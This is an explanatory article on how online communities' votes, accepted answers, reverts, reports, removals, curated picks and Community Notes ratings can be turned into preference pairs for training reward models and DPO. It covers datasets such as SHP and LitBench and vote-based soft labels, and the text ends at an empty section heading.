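# Community votes, reports, removals and curated picks as preference data for AI models

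## Which judgments do online communities record, and how can a model learn from them?

Preference data are records of which texts people prefer. Developers of AI language models, the systems behind chatbots, use them to teach a model which of its possible answers people would rather get. For the best-known models, paid workers produce most of these records. Online communities produce something similar without being commissioned, because a site that depends on its members' writing has to sort it. Members vote on comments, report abuse, undo bad edits and pick out good contributions, and the site logs these actions. The logs cover a great deal of text. Reddit, a site of topic communities called subreddits, took in 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by ailewu from the company's safety policy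 team.

### What the sites record

Votes are the most familiar of these acts. If 12 people vote a Reddit comment up and 4 vote it down, its score, or karma, is 8. A comment with 108 votes up and 100 down also scores 8, though opinion on it was much more evenly split. Reddit shows the highest-scoring comments first by default, but *What Is Reddit?* explains that readers can sort by "controversial" instead to see comments with many votes in both directions. Sites also differ in what they want a vote to mean, though a dataset would record each upvote or recommendation as the same +1. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the help page *What should I do when someone answers my question?* tells members to vote up answers that are "helpful and well-researched". The New York Times' *The Comments Section* invites readers to recommend comments they "like or agree with".

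On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can also accept one answer by putting a check mark on it. A programmer who asked why a script crashes, for example, might accept the answer that stopped the crash. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, the mark means only that the answer "worked for them personally". Some askers never return to accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better answer arrives.

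Removals often follow user reports. *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014) describes how Facebook took down a still of two men kissing, from the British soap *EastEnders*, after several users reported it as graphic sexual content. Facebook restored the image and apologised after a public row. Some reporting tools of the time accepted a single click with no reason given, while YouTube offered menus and sub-menus, so the wording of a complaint depends on the site. According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, company staff enforce a sitewide policy, and volunteer moderators set and enforce the rules of their own subreddits. Reddit's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2023 attributed close to 72% of moderators' removals to Automod, a tool that applies rules the moderators have written in advance, so often no person looks at the item.

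A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier edit on a wiki. *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (2023) covers six months of edits in 47 languages, in which editors reverted 8% of all edits and 28% of those by unregistered users. In one sample record, from 5 July 2022, an unregistered user added 45 bytes of vandalism to the English Wikipedia article on the balaclava and gave "grammar" as the reason. The edit was later reverted. Wikipedia's help page on reverting asks editors to say briefly why they are undoing an edit. It also describes rollback, a faster button for administrators and editors with special permission, which undoes all of the last editor's consecutive changes and fills in a stock explanation. Rollback is mainly for obvious vandalism.

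Curated picks come from an editor, a moderator or some community process. Moderators at the New York Times choose "NYT Picks" to show the breadth, depth and diversity of a discussion, so each pick is partly a judgment about the whole selection. A moderator who already has two comments from one side of an argument may next choose a slightly weaker comment from the other side. *Making the Pick*, by He, Gu and colleagues, found that only about 3% of comments were picks (19,727 of 615,087) on 2019 articles with at least one pick.

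In Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking program on X (formerly Twitter), contributors write short notes giving context to posts they find misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if enough raters "from different points of view" find it helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026) covers the program's first four years, to January 2025. The post with the most notes was Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his mugshot, which drew 90 notes. None of them had reached "helpful" status when the paper was written.

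| Signal | Who acts | The question | Who sees the result | What silence can mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Registered readers; on Stack Overflow, members who have earned the right | Up or down, with or without guidance on what earns a vote | Everyone sees the score | Indifference, or nobody saw the item |
| Accepted answer | The asker alone | Which answer best solves the problem? | Everyone sees the check mark | No answer worked, or the asker never came back |
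| Report | Any user who objects | Which category of offence is this? On some sites, nothing beyond the click | Moderators or staff; on some sites the person who reported | Nobody objected, nobody saw it, or nobody bothered |
| Removal | Moderators, company staff or an automatic rule | Does this break a rule of the site or the community? | Often only those who run the site, since the content disappears | Someone approved the item, or nobody reviewed it |
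| Revert | Almost any editor | Is the page better without this edit, and why? | Everyone, in the page history | Presumed agreement, until someone objects |
| Curated pick | Editors or moderators | Which contributions deserve to stand out? | Every reader | The item lost out, or nobody considered it |
| Community Notes rating | Volunteers with a six-month-old account, a verified phone number and a clean record | Is the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful? | Anyone can download the ratings; the public sees only "helpful" notes | Too few ratings, or no agreement across viewpoints |

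The last column is harder to interpret than it may seem. On Wikipedia, an edit has "presumed consensus" until somebody disputes or reverts it. Yet Wikipedia's essay on silence and consensus lists five reasons why a contribution might get no response: it may be right and need no comment, it may be such nonsense that nobody wants to waste energy on it, or nobody may have read it, understood it or cared about it. Only the first is approval. Picks pose the same problem. He et al. discarded 585,890 comments under articles where moderators had picked nothing, because they couldn't tell what those moderators would have preferred. Among 1.6 million Community Notes, Mohammadi et al. found 87.7% still at "Needs More Ratings" and 8.3% at "Helpful". Treating "not displayed" as "bad" would therefore count as failures about 1.4 million notes on which raters had reached no verdict.

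### From a log to a trained model

Before a model can learn from such a log, someone has to convert it into training examples, usually preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which response is preferred. Some community signals are already close to this form. A revert supplies two versions of the same page. An accepted answer can be paired with other answers to the same question, and a picked comment with unpicked ones under the same article. Votes need more processing. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, pairs comments on the same Reddit post and uses their scores to determine which is preferred. Reports and removals are the hardest to convert because they concern a single text, with no alternative to compare it with. Some training methods can use this kind of data too. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,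 Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which can learn from single responses that users have marked with a thumbs up or down.

With enough pairs, a developer can train a reward model. This is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it reads a prompt and a response and puts out one number, the reward, for how good the response is. Nobody tells it what the number should be. The developer assumes that the numbers predict choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

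P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

rA and rB are the rewards of the two responses, and P is the chance that a person prefers A. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 in A's favour gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. For each pair, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled choice. If A's reward is higher by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the label is A and 1.31 when it is B. Training makes small corrections over many thousands of pairs, which move the rewards towards values that fit the labels.

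The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A model can therefore learn from the pairs which of two responses is better and roughly by how much, but not whether either is good. Lambert makes the same point about the labels, noting that the winner is often only the better of the two responses and that both may be wrong. The formula also has no term for who made the judgment. If half a community strongly prefers one response and half strongly prefers the other, the pair gets the same 50% as one where nobody cares which response wins.

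In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Without it, the language model can produce odd text that earns a high reward only because the reward model was never trained on anything like it.

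Direct preference optimization (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs and keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. It replaces the reward with a constant β times the logarithm of a ratio, the probability the model now gives a response divided by the probability the frozen copy gives it. The constant controls how far the model may drift from the copy. Suppose β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The ratios are 2 and ½, the difference of their logarithms is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns that into an 80% chance that A is preferred to B. Training adjusts the model to make these chances fit the labels. With either method, errors in the labels carry over into the model.

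### Paid annotators and community members

Developers who pay for annotation try to control where the labels come from. They write detailed instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases, and hire a data company to find the workers. A worker sees two responses and says which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers commonly reduce to a win or loss before training. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic typically asked people to choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. This control costs money. Lambert gives about $500,000 as an example of a smaller contract, with data delivered in weekly batches, and expects developers to throw away much of the early data.

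Annotators can still be biased. They can give too much weight to the opening words of a response, and they tend to favour longer responses, certain kinds of formatting, and answers that flatter the person asking. Outsiders can seldom check how strong these biases are. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

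Community members work under almost none of these conditions. Usually nobody shows them two texts side by side. They react to whatever they come across, for their own reasons, and mostly in public, where the running score is visible and a revert appears in the page history under the editor's name or IP address. Sites also reward judging. On Stack Overflow, accepting someone else's answer earns the asker 2 reputation points and the answer's author 15. New Community Notes contributors need to build up standing before they can write notes. Contributors gain standing when their rating matches the status the note eventually gets, so a rating may be partly a guess at how others will rate.

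Still, the records already exist, in quantities that no annotation budget would buy. People wrote the texts for each other, and the judges often had something at stake, such as a program that would not run or an article they had spent weeks on, whereas a paid annotator has no use for the answer. Askell and colleagues turned to public data because good human feedback on a model's own output may be expensive. They first trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on data from Stack Exchange (the network to which Stack Overflow belongs), Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on smaller sets of more specific judgments. That order also makes sense given a weakness of the community data. Lambert stresses that preference pairs work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, whereas Reddit comments come from people.

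The main difficulty is that logs record actions, and preferences have to be inferred from them. Wikidata, the structured database that volunteers run alongside Wikipedia, offers a rare chance to measure how accurate such inferences are. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) describes a collection of 82 million manual edits in which the organisers labelled an edit as vandalism if a privileged editor had rolled it back. About 200,000 edits received that label, and a manual check suggested that 86% of them were vandalism. Vandalism that was never rolled back is harder to count, because the community does not review every edit.

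For *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017), reviewers read samples of reverted and unreverted ordinary edits by users without trusted status. Of the reverted edits, 68% were deliberate vandalism and 92% were damaging in some way, compared with 1% and 4% of the unreverted edits. Editors had used methods other than rollback to undo 37% of the vandalism that the reviewers identified, so counting only rollbacks would have missed that share.

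These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to use reverts, but a revert's reliability depends on what one infers from it. A revert is fairly good evidence that an edit did harm, but the same log entry is much weaker evidence that the editor meant harm. Vandalism is also about as favourable a case as one could choose, since Wikidata defines it and a reviewer can compare an edit with that definition. No such definition exists for what an upvote on a joke or a political comment ought to mean.

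*ORES* (2019), on a service that scores Wikipedia edits by machine learning, warns against relying on traces of human decisions "without understanding the conditions of their production". The service's developers asked volunteer Wikipedians to label edits on a form that separated damaging edits made in good faith from vandalism, and they hid the name of the person who had made each edit.

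## How are votes turned into preference pairs?

An upvote has no agreed meaning, so it can't be checked for accuracy. But votes are plentiful, and researchers have built several large preference datasets from them. Comparing raw vote counts isn't enough, because a count also reflects how busy the page was and how long the text had been on it. Whoever builds the dataset has to decide which comparisons to trust.

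### Stack Exchange scores, Reddit threads and Wikipedia reverts

Askell and colleagues described an early recipe in 2021. They computed a score for each answer on Stack Exchange:

score = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

Answers with a negative vote count got a score of −1. An accepted answer with 7 upvotes scores 4, because log2(7 + 1) is 3 and acceptance adds 1. Another answer to the same question with 10 upvotes scores 3, because log2(10 + 1) is about 3.46, which rounds down to 3. The accepted answer is therefore preferred, even though it has fewer votes. Acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes. The other answer would need 11 upvotes to tie and 22 to win.

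The logarithm also makes the scale coarser at higher vote counts. Answers with 22 and 44 upvotes get the same score, as do answers with 5 and 10. But answers with 10 and 11 get different scores because they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. The researchers drew two answers with different scores from each question and skipped questions that had no such pair. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

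For Reddit, they took pairs of comment threads under the same post that differed only in the last comment, and labelled the thread whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. The method doesn't account for posting times, so a comment could win because it had been up longer. They left out deleted comments and bots, and used only subreddits they thought had the best data, such as askscience, changemyview and WritingPrompts. They excluded AmItheAsshole, where users judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with a test of moral judgment they planned to use later. Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs.

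The Wikipedia pairs come from edits, not votes. The researchers looked for edits whose comments said they were reverting suspected vandalism, took the affected sections of the page before and after each edit, and labelled the restored version as better. This gave another 1.4 million pairs. In the mixture of all three sources, about 70% of the pairs come from Stack Exchange.

The models went through an extra stage of training on these pairs before training on smaller final datasets. Those datasets included summaries ranked by paid workers, a common-sense test called HellaSwag (which asks for the most sensible continuation of a description), and five sets of ethical questions. With 500 pairs of final data, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Smaller models did not seem to benefit. With 5,000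 final pairs, the larger models still gained, but less. These gains came even though Stack Exchange answers have little in common with summaries or ethical dilemmas.

The form of the pairs also affected accuracy. In a ranked pair, text A is preferred to text B. Askell and colleagues replaced each ranked pair with two binary ones. In the first, A with the word "good" in front of it is preferred to A with "bad" in front. In the second, B with "bad" in front is preferred to B with "good" in front. The model learns to call each text good or bad and never compares A with B directly. Averaged over the final tests, models that had trained on binary pairs were 5 percentage points more accurate than those that had trained on ranked pairs at 500 final pairs, and 2 points more accurate at 5,000.

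This surprised some of the researchers, since a preference model is supposed to learn a ranking. Their explanation is that ranked pairs give every text a place on a scale, which the model has to unlearn first if the final task orders texts differently. They tested this on artificial data, a list of 676 two-letter symbols in random order, where the final task was to learn the order from pairs. Some models first trained on the same list with 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps. Another first trained only on labels that marked the top half of the list "good" and the bottom half "bad". The earlier training helped less as the number of swaps grew, and with enough swaps it was worse than none. The good and bad labels helped about as much as a moderately scrambled list. If community votes behave the same way, the exact order of comments in a thread is worth learning only for a task that ranks texts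 much as that community does.

When the researchers trained on binary preference pairs alone, the extra training stage helped if there was very little data for the final stage but did harm if there was more. It helped consistently only when the model also learned to predict the winner's text, as in ordinary language modelling. The researchers suspected that a model trained on pairs alone picks up trivial features, such as length or word frequency, that don't carry over to other tasks.

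A side experiment kept the winning Reddit threads but replaced each loser with text from a language model. Training on these pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to the summaries, with mixed results on the ethical questions. The first two tests contain model-written text, which may explain the gains. Votes still determined the winners, but a text could now lose simply because a machine had written it.

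### Posting times and the Stanford dataset

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), released in 2023 by Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky, contains 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, including askculinary, legaladvice and askhistorians. A comment posted early tends to collect more votes because more people see it, so SHP keeps only pairs in which the later comment has the higher score. It would exclude a pair in which a comment from 9 a.m. has 80 points and one from noon has 50, because the three-hour start may explain the difference. It would keep the pair if the noon comment had the 80 points, since overtaking the other comment despite starting later is better evidence that readers preferred it.

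The dataset's documentation reverses this rule in its list of selection criteria, which requires the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other one. The introduction gives the rule as described above, and the data match it. Each record has a field for how many seconds after the other comment the preferred one appeared, and this value is never negative. Anyone who rebuilt the dataset from the list of criteria alone would keep the pairs the rule is meant to remove.

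SHP also requires the post to be an unedited text post from before 2023, with no adult content and a score of at least 10. Each comment needs a score of at least 2. SHP defines a score as upvotes minus downvotes plus one, so a comment with one upvote and no downvotes qualifies. Comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's author are excluded. Each subreddit had to have at least 100,000 subscribers and posts that ask for something. Its readers also had to value answers for their helpfulness, and the answers had to rest on more than personal experience. By these criteria, askscience is suitable but AskAmericans is not.

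In one record from askculinary, someone asked how to take apart about 10 pounds of raspberries down to the individual seeds. One comment suggested Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. Another explained that raspberry juice makes a bright stain that fades within weeks, and hoped an unnamed woman would get nice photos of the stains on her dress. *SHP-2*, a larger successor to the dataset, includes the same record with scores and times. The enzyme comment scored 340 and the stain comment 166. The enzyme comment scored higher despite being posted two seconds later, so the pair qualifies, with a score ratio of about 2.05.

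The label looks right here, since the stain comment does not answer the question. But 165 more people voted it up than down, so a comment can score highly without answering the question. The rule is also blunt. The enzyme comment was posted two seconds after the stain comment. If it had been posted three seconds sooner, SHP would have dropped the pair, even though a one-second head start could hardly have produced a 174-point lead. The rule uses only the order of posting, not how many people saw each comment. Scores are also public, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so the result may differ from what the same readers would have chosen independently.

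SHP's documentation advises against training on all of the pairs. A comment with twice the score of another gives a stronger signal than one that is ahead by a single vote, and a few large discussions can dominate the training if the number of pairs per post isn't limited. In a test on askculinary, one version of FLAN-T5-xl, an open language model from Google, was trained only on pairs with a score ratio of at least 2, with no more than five pairs from any post. It was more accurate than a version trained without those limits on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, including pairs with ratios below 2, which the filter had excluded from its training data.

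They also trained two general preference models, called SteamSHP, on SHP and a set of helpfulness judgments that Anthropic had collected on chatbot answers. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, picked the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs, and the smaller one, with 780 million, did so in 72.0%. Guessing would give 50%. According to Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, the smaller model was trained on only 125,000 of the 392,000 available examples because of the ratio filter, the limit of five pairs per post and a limit on text length. Its accuracy ranged from 67% on askbaking to 82% on asksocialscience, but the 82% is uncertain because SHP has only 188 test pairs from asksocialscience.

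SteamSHP normally takes two responses and predicts which is better. To score a single response, as RLHF requires, a developer puts it in the first position and leaves the second almost empty. The reward is the probability the model gives to the first response being better. In Stanford NLP's example, a cook ordered 5 pounds of limes and received 50, and the suggestion to freeze the juice and zest in small quantities gets a reward of 0.86. Nearly every response scores between 0.8 and 1 this way, because almost any response is better than an empty one. Choosing between two responses by comparing their rewards is only half a percentage point less accurate than giving the model both together.

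The accuracy depends on the model having seen similar communities. Stanford warns that a model trained on one subreddit, such as askculinary, does poorly on an unrelated one, such as askcarguys. This is somewhat surprising, since both subreddits consist of practical questions and answers. *SHP-2* widened the range of communities to 70 subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites, with 4.8 million pairs. It also includes pairs with much smaller vote counts. In one pair from a site about academic life, an answer with 5 votes is preferred to one with 2 that was posted more than six hours earlier.

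### Using the size of the lead

Whether two responses scored 5 and 2 or 340 and 166, the label normally records only that the first one won. In *VPO*, Cho, Park and Lee (2024) argue that this wastes information, and give the example of an SHP discussion about halving the sugar in a cheesecake. The top comment explained that sugar balances the rich ingredients, and had 101 points. Three others, from people who also cut the sugar, had 15, 14 and 9. Ordinary training treats 15 against 14 as just as clear a win as 101 against 9.

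Their method, vote-based preference optimization, replaces the yes-or-no label with a probability, often called a soft label. Let θ be the unknown probability that a reader prefers the first response. Before looking at any votes, the method assumes that θ follows a Beta(c, c) distribution, which is symmetrical around one half. It then treats every vote as one reader's choice between the two responses and updates the distribution. The label is the mean of the result:

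label = (v1 + c)/(v1 + v2 + 2c)

Here v1 and v2 are the vote counts, and c controls how strongly the formula pulls the label towards one half. Cho and colleagues set c to 1, which makes all values of θ equally likely before any votes are counted. A pair with 5 votes against 3 gets a label of 6/10, or 0.60. The raspberry pair, with 340 against 166, gets 341/508, or about 0.67. The cheesecake comments with 15 and 14 points get 0.52, and those with 101 and 9 get 0.91.

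Soft labels set a finite target for the difference in reward between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the penalty for a pair is smallest when the predicted probability equals the label, which means a reward difference of about 0.41 for 5 against 3 and about 0.71 for the raspberry pair. With the usual label of 1, widening the difference always reduces the penalty a little further, so DPO can keep pushing the two responses apart and move the model far from its starting point. When Cho and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on SHP, the difference kept growing under ordinary DPO and levelled off under their version.

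The label from 506 votes is only slightly higher than the label from 8 because the formula combines how divided the readers are with how much evidence there is, and the amount of evidence soon stops mattering. Under the method's assumptions, a result of 5 to 3 leaves about a one-in-four chance that most readers would prefer the other response, while 340 to 166 leaves practically none. Yet a pair with 20 votes against 9 gets a label of 0.68, slightly above the raspberry pair.

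The assumptions also differ from how Reddit works. A reader can upvote both comments, or vote on one without seeing the other. The formula uses Reddit scores, which are upvotes minus downvotes and so don't show how evenly the votes on each comment were split. So 0.67 is better understood as a weight for the raspberry pair than as an estimate that two thirds of cooks would choose the enzyme.

In another of their examples, the weighting helps with one pair of comments but not another. Someone asked why the same shower water feels different on the head and on the body. The top comment, with 6,018 points, explained that skin senses the flow of heat rather than temperature. A one-line comment about unevenly distributed nerves had 21 points, and a fuller one about hair absorbing heat had 9. Cho and colleagues consider the comment about nerves engaging but not a clear answer. The formula gives the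 top comment 0.996 against it, so the model learns that preference strongly. But the comment about nerves still gets 0.69 against the one about hair, more than the enzyme comment gets in the raspberry pair.

In their main experiment, they trained models on SHP, with at most five pairs per post, and asked GPT-4-Turbo to compare the answers with those of the model before preference training. Ordinary DPO made LLaMA's answers worse, winning only 33% of comparisons on a general set of instructions, while the vote-based version won 55%. Much of that improvement seems to come from using soft labels, whether or not they are based on votes, since a simpler method that treats every label as having a 30% chance of being wrong won 52%. For the smaller Pythia model, ordinary DPO won 56% and the vote-based version 57%, a difference within the margin of error. The vote counts may help, but the evidence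 for this is weaker than the comparison with ordinary DPO suggests.

### Story pairs from r/WritingPrompts

Fiction is a harder test than questions about cooking or physics, because two very different stories can both be good responses to the same prompt. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where one user posts an idea for a story and others write it. Its training set has 43,827 pairs of stories posted before 2023, and its test set has 2,480 pairs of later ones.

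They removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Then they formed pairs in which the winning story was the later one and its lead was at least 25% of its own vote count. A story therefore needs at least 14 upvotes to beat one with 10, since a lead of 3 is less than a quarter of 13.

The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so a reward model could have done quite well by counting words. To prevent this, the researchers sorted the pairs by difference in length and removed some until longer and shorter winners were balanced at every size of difference. This makes length useless as a clue, even though some of the longer stories may have won because they had more in them.

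To test the effect of the filters, Fein and colleagues trained reward models on less carefully chosen data, using a Llama model with about a billion parameters. With 395,000 pairs that ignored posting time, accuracy on the test set levelled off at 65%. With more than a million pairs that accounted for posting time but not length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story. Both models did worse than one trained on the 43,827 selected pairs. The comparison favours the selected data, however, because the test set went through the same filters. These were designed to make length useless for predicting the preferred story, so a model that relies on length scores worse.

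The researchers mainly compared trained reward models with prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models instructed to read two stories and choose one. They tried several sets of instructions. In some they asked about qualities such as imagery and tension, and in others they asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. They kept the instructions that worked best for each family of models.

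| Method | Agreement with the Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula | 78% |
| Trained model that answers "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Trained model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| Best prompted judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge | 70% |
| Small open models as prompted judges | 58–60% |

The best of the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, so small models trained on the community's past choices beat much larger ones that were not. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and a judge built on a current model might well do better. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) also found that reward models beat prompted judges on a different set of writing preferences, but both were much closer to chance, averaging 58.2% and 53.9% respectively.

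General reward models have not matched the 78% on LitBench. In tests by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), reported in *EnGRICH*, six public ones scored between 57% and 70% on its pairs. Their own best model, trained on 60,000 pairs of many kinds, including some from LitBench, also reached about 70%. As with SHP, training on the same community's votes seems to matter a great deal. That makes the 78% less impressive as a measure of literary judgment, because the model may partly have learned what this subreddit likes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, the winners often had an unexpected twist, a punchline or some wordplay.

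In a further test of the reward model on new material, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. The reward model ranked them, and 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain compared the top story with the bottom one. The workers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same task. So some of what the reward model learned from Reddit carries over to other readers and to machine-written stories. But the workers still often preferred the bottom story, even though one would expect the clearest difference between the best and worst of 64.

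### What each filter keeps and discards

A small invented thread shows the effect of these choices. Suppose its four comments, in order of appearance, have final scores of 12, 50, 5 and 60. They can form six pairs.

| Scores in the pair | Winner posted later? | Winner has at least twice the score? | Both score at least 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 50 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 60 and 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
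| 60 and 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 50 and 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50 and 5 | No | Yes | No |
| 12 and 5 | No | Yes | No |

The posting-time rule alone keeps four pairs. It discards the pair scoring 50 and 5, where readers may well have had a strong preference, and keeps the pair scoring 60 and 50, whose order could easily have been reversed. Adding the ratio filter removes that close pair, and a minimum score of 10 then leaves only two pairs, neither of which includes the comment with 5 points.

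A minimum score protects against pairs that depend on one or two voters, but it also removes the texts a community liked least. In LitBench, even the losing stories had at least 10 upvotes, and many were close to that minimum. A reward model trained on them learns to tell a well-liked story from a moderately liked one, but its training data contains no stories that readers rejected. SHP's minimum of 2 is much lower but still excludes anything with more downvotes than upvotes. The Stack Exchange recipe of Askell and colleagues includes such answers and gives them a score of −1, so they can appear in its pairs.

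A fixed minimum also doesn't suit every subreddit, since ten points may be a high score in a quiet one and unremarkable in a busy one. Some researchers therefore use relative thresholds. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) labels content in the top quarter of scores as desirable and content in the bottom half as undesirable, and leaves the quarter in between unlabeled. *KARMA* (2026) counts a comment as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of the score of the comment it replies to. Both rules label single texts instead of pairs.

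The ratio filter adjusts for traffic too, but it doesn't account for the number of votes. A pair with scores of 4 and 2 passes a minimum ratio of 2, though two voters could account for the difference. A pair with 340 and 200 fails, despite a lead of 140. The soft labels in *VPO* keep both pairs and give them almost equal weight, 0.625 and 0.629. A ratio filter also discards most of the cases where a community had no clear favourite. This makes the training data cleaner, but a model trained only on decisive wins learns little about recognising when two answers are about equally good.

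A limit on pairs per post affects how much each discussion counts in training. SHP takes at most 50 comments from a post, which could still yield 1,225 pairs. If the last of the 50 had the highest score, it would be the preferred comment in 49 pairs, and the model would read it 49 times. SHP's makers warn that such repetition makes it easy for a model to memorise particular comments instead of learning what made them popular. SteamSHP's limit of five pairs per post prevents most of this repetition, and Askell and colleagues drew only one pair from each question or post. A limit gives the model a wider range of questions, but it discards the most pairs from large discussions, which tend to have the most voters and so the most reliable scores.

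## What do reports and removals record, and how are they turned into labels?

Datasets built from votes contain little of what communities reject. Reports and removals cover that material, but each applies to a single text, so researchers usually use them to label texts as violations or as acceptable. The label "acceptable" is harder to justify, since a text can stay up because no moderator looked at it.

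### Why people report, and how often sites agree

Crawford and Gillespie describe the one-click report as a technical version of "I object". Sites with menus let users name the type of offence, but users can't say how serious they think it is, or that a video disturbs them but should stay up. YouTube's staff made that last judgment themselves in 2009, after many users flagged footage of Neda, an Iranian woman whom military police had shot during street protests. The flags correctly identified a breach of the site's rules on violence, but they didn't predict YouTube's decision to keep the video up as newsworthy.

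Counting flags doesn't show how strongly a community objects either, because only a tiny fraction of viewers ever flag anything. Crawford and Gillespie note that viewers who don't flag may approve of the content, not care, not know about the flag button, or expect it to do nothing. Some may take offence but still believe that the site shouldn't remove anything.

In *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 people who had recently flagged content, most of them from marginalised groups. The participants relied on their own sense of right and wrong more than on the site's rules, which few of them had read. They then picked the menu category closest to their judgment, so a report that names a rule may not reflect a judgment about that rule. Many wanted to protect other people, such as their children. One man said he might flag a post "without even checking it"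 if a friend asked him to.

Other participants objected to posts without reporting them. One woman thought Twitter should remove a post that called a sexual assault victim a liar, but she didn't flag it because she expected the company to treat it as an opinion. The man who trusted his friends' requests also "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would spread and attract more flags. In a dataset built from votes, his likes would count as approval.

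A text box might capture some of this. In *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms*, Shim and Jhaver (2024) had 2,936 people in the United States flag a post through one of 54 versions of a reporting form. Those who got a text box felt they had more of a say. The experiment did not measure whether their reports became more accurate.

Accuracy is easier to study where staff check the reports, as they did on Yahoo Answers, a question-and-answer site that has since closed. Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues (2015), in *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering*, analysed 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013. Users who made more reports also had more reports upheld by the inspectors, with a correlation of 0.80 for reports on questions and 0.92 for reports on answers. Kayes and colleagues conclude that a reported post very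 probably broke the rules, but the correlation doesn't measure the share of reports that were upheld. It would have been a perfect 1 if the inspectors had upheld exactly half of each user's reports.

Reports were a poorer guide to which users were abusive. About 40% of the users Yahoo suspended had never been reported. Raw report counts, like vote counts, also partly reflect how much a user posts. To adjust for this, Kayes and colleagues took each user's number of upheld reports and subtracted the number expected for someone with that many posts. Yahoo had suspended 52% of the top 1% of askers by raw count, and 64% of the top 1% by adjusted count.

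Article 16 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone report content they consider illegal. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) notes that these reports, called notices, must give reasons. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first transparency reports that eight large platforms published under the Act in a common format, covering the second half of 2025. Facebook reported about 155,000 actions following notices and 172 million on its own initiative. YouTube reported 419,000 and 30 million. These figures count actions, not notices received, so they don't show what share of notices the platforms acted on.

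They also differ from the EU's public database, where platforms must record each action separately. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions following notices, while the database contains 1.76 million. The EU gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with expertise in illegal content, but some couldn't find their own reports in the database. In *There is literally zero funding* (2026), one participant recalled seeing perhaps fewer than ten of their organisation's reports there, though it had sent tens.

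The removal rate is known for one trusted flagger, the French association Point de Contact. According to Better Internet for Kids, it sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and platforms removed 28,800 pieces of content, or 97%. The association assesses what people send in. INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026) lists 122,317 reports received and 45,086 pieces of content classified as illegal. The removal rate for intimate images shared without consent was lower, at 64%.

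Reports from ordinary users seem to succeed less often. Jodel's *July 2025* (2026), a transparency report on the social app's users in Saudi Arabia, lists 675,077 reports of discrimination and violence and 475,876 enforcement actions, or about 70 actions for every 100 reports. This ratio is only a rough guide, because several people can report the same post and one report can lead to more than one action. Still, a notice from a specialist organisation is better evidence of a violation than one user's report, and a dataset that labels both as "reported" doesn't preserve that difference.

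### How researchers collected and sorted removed comments

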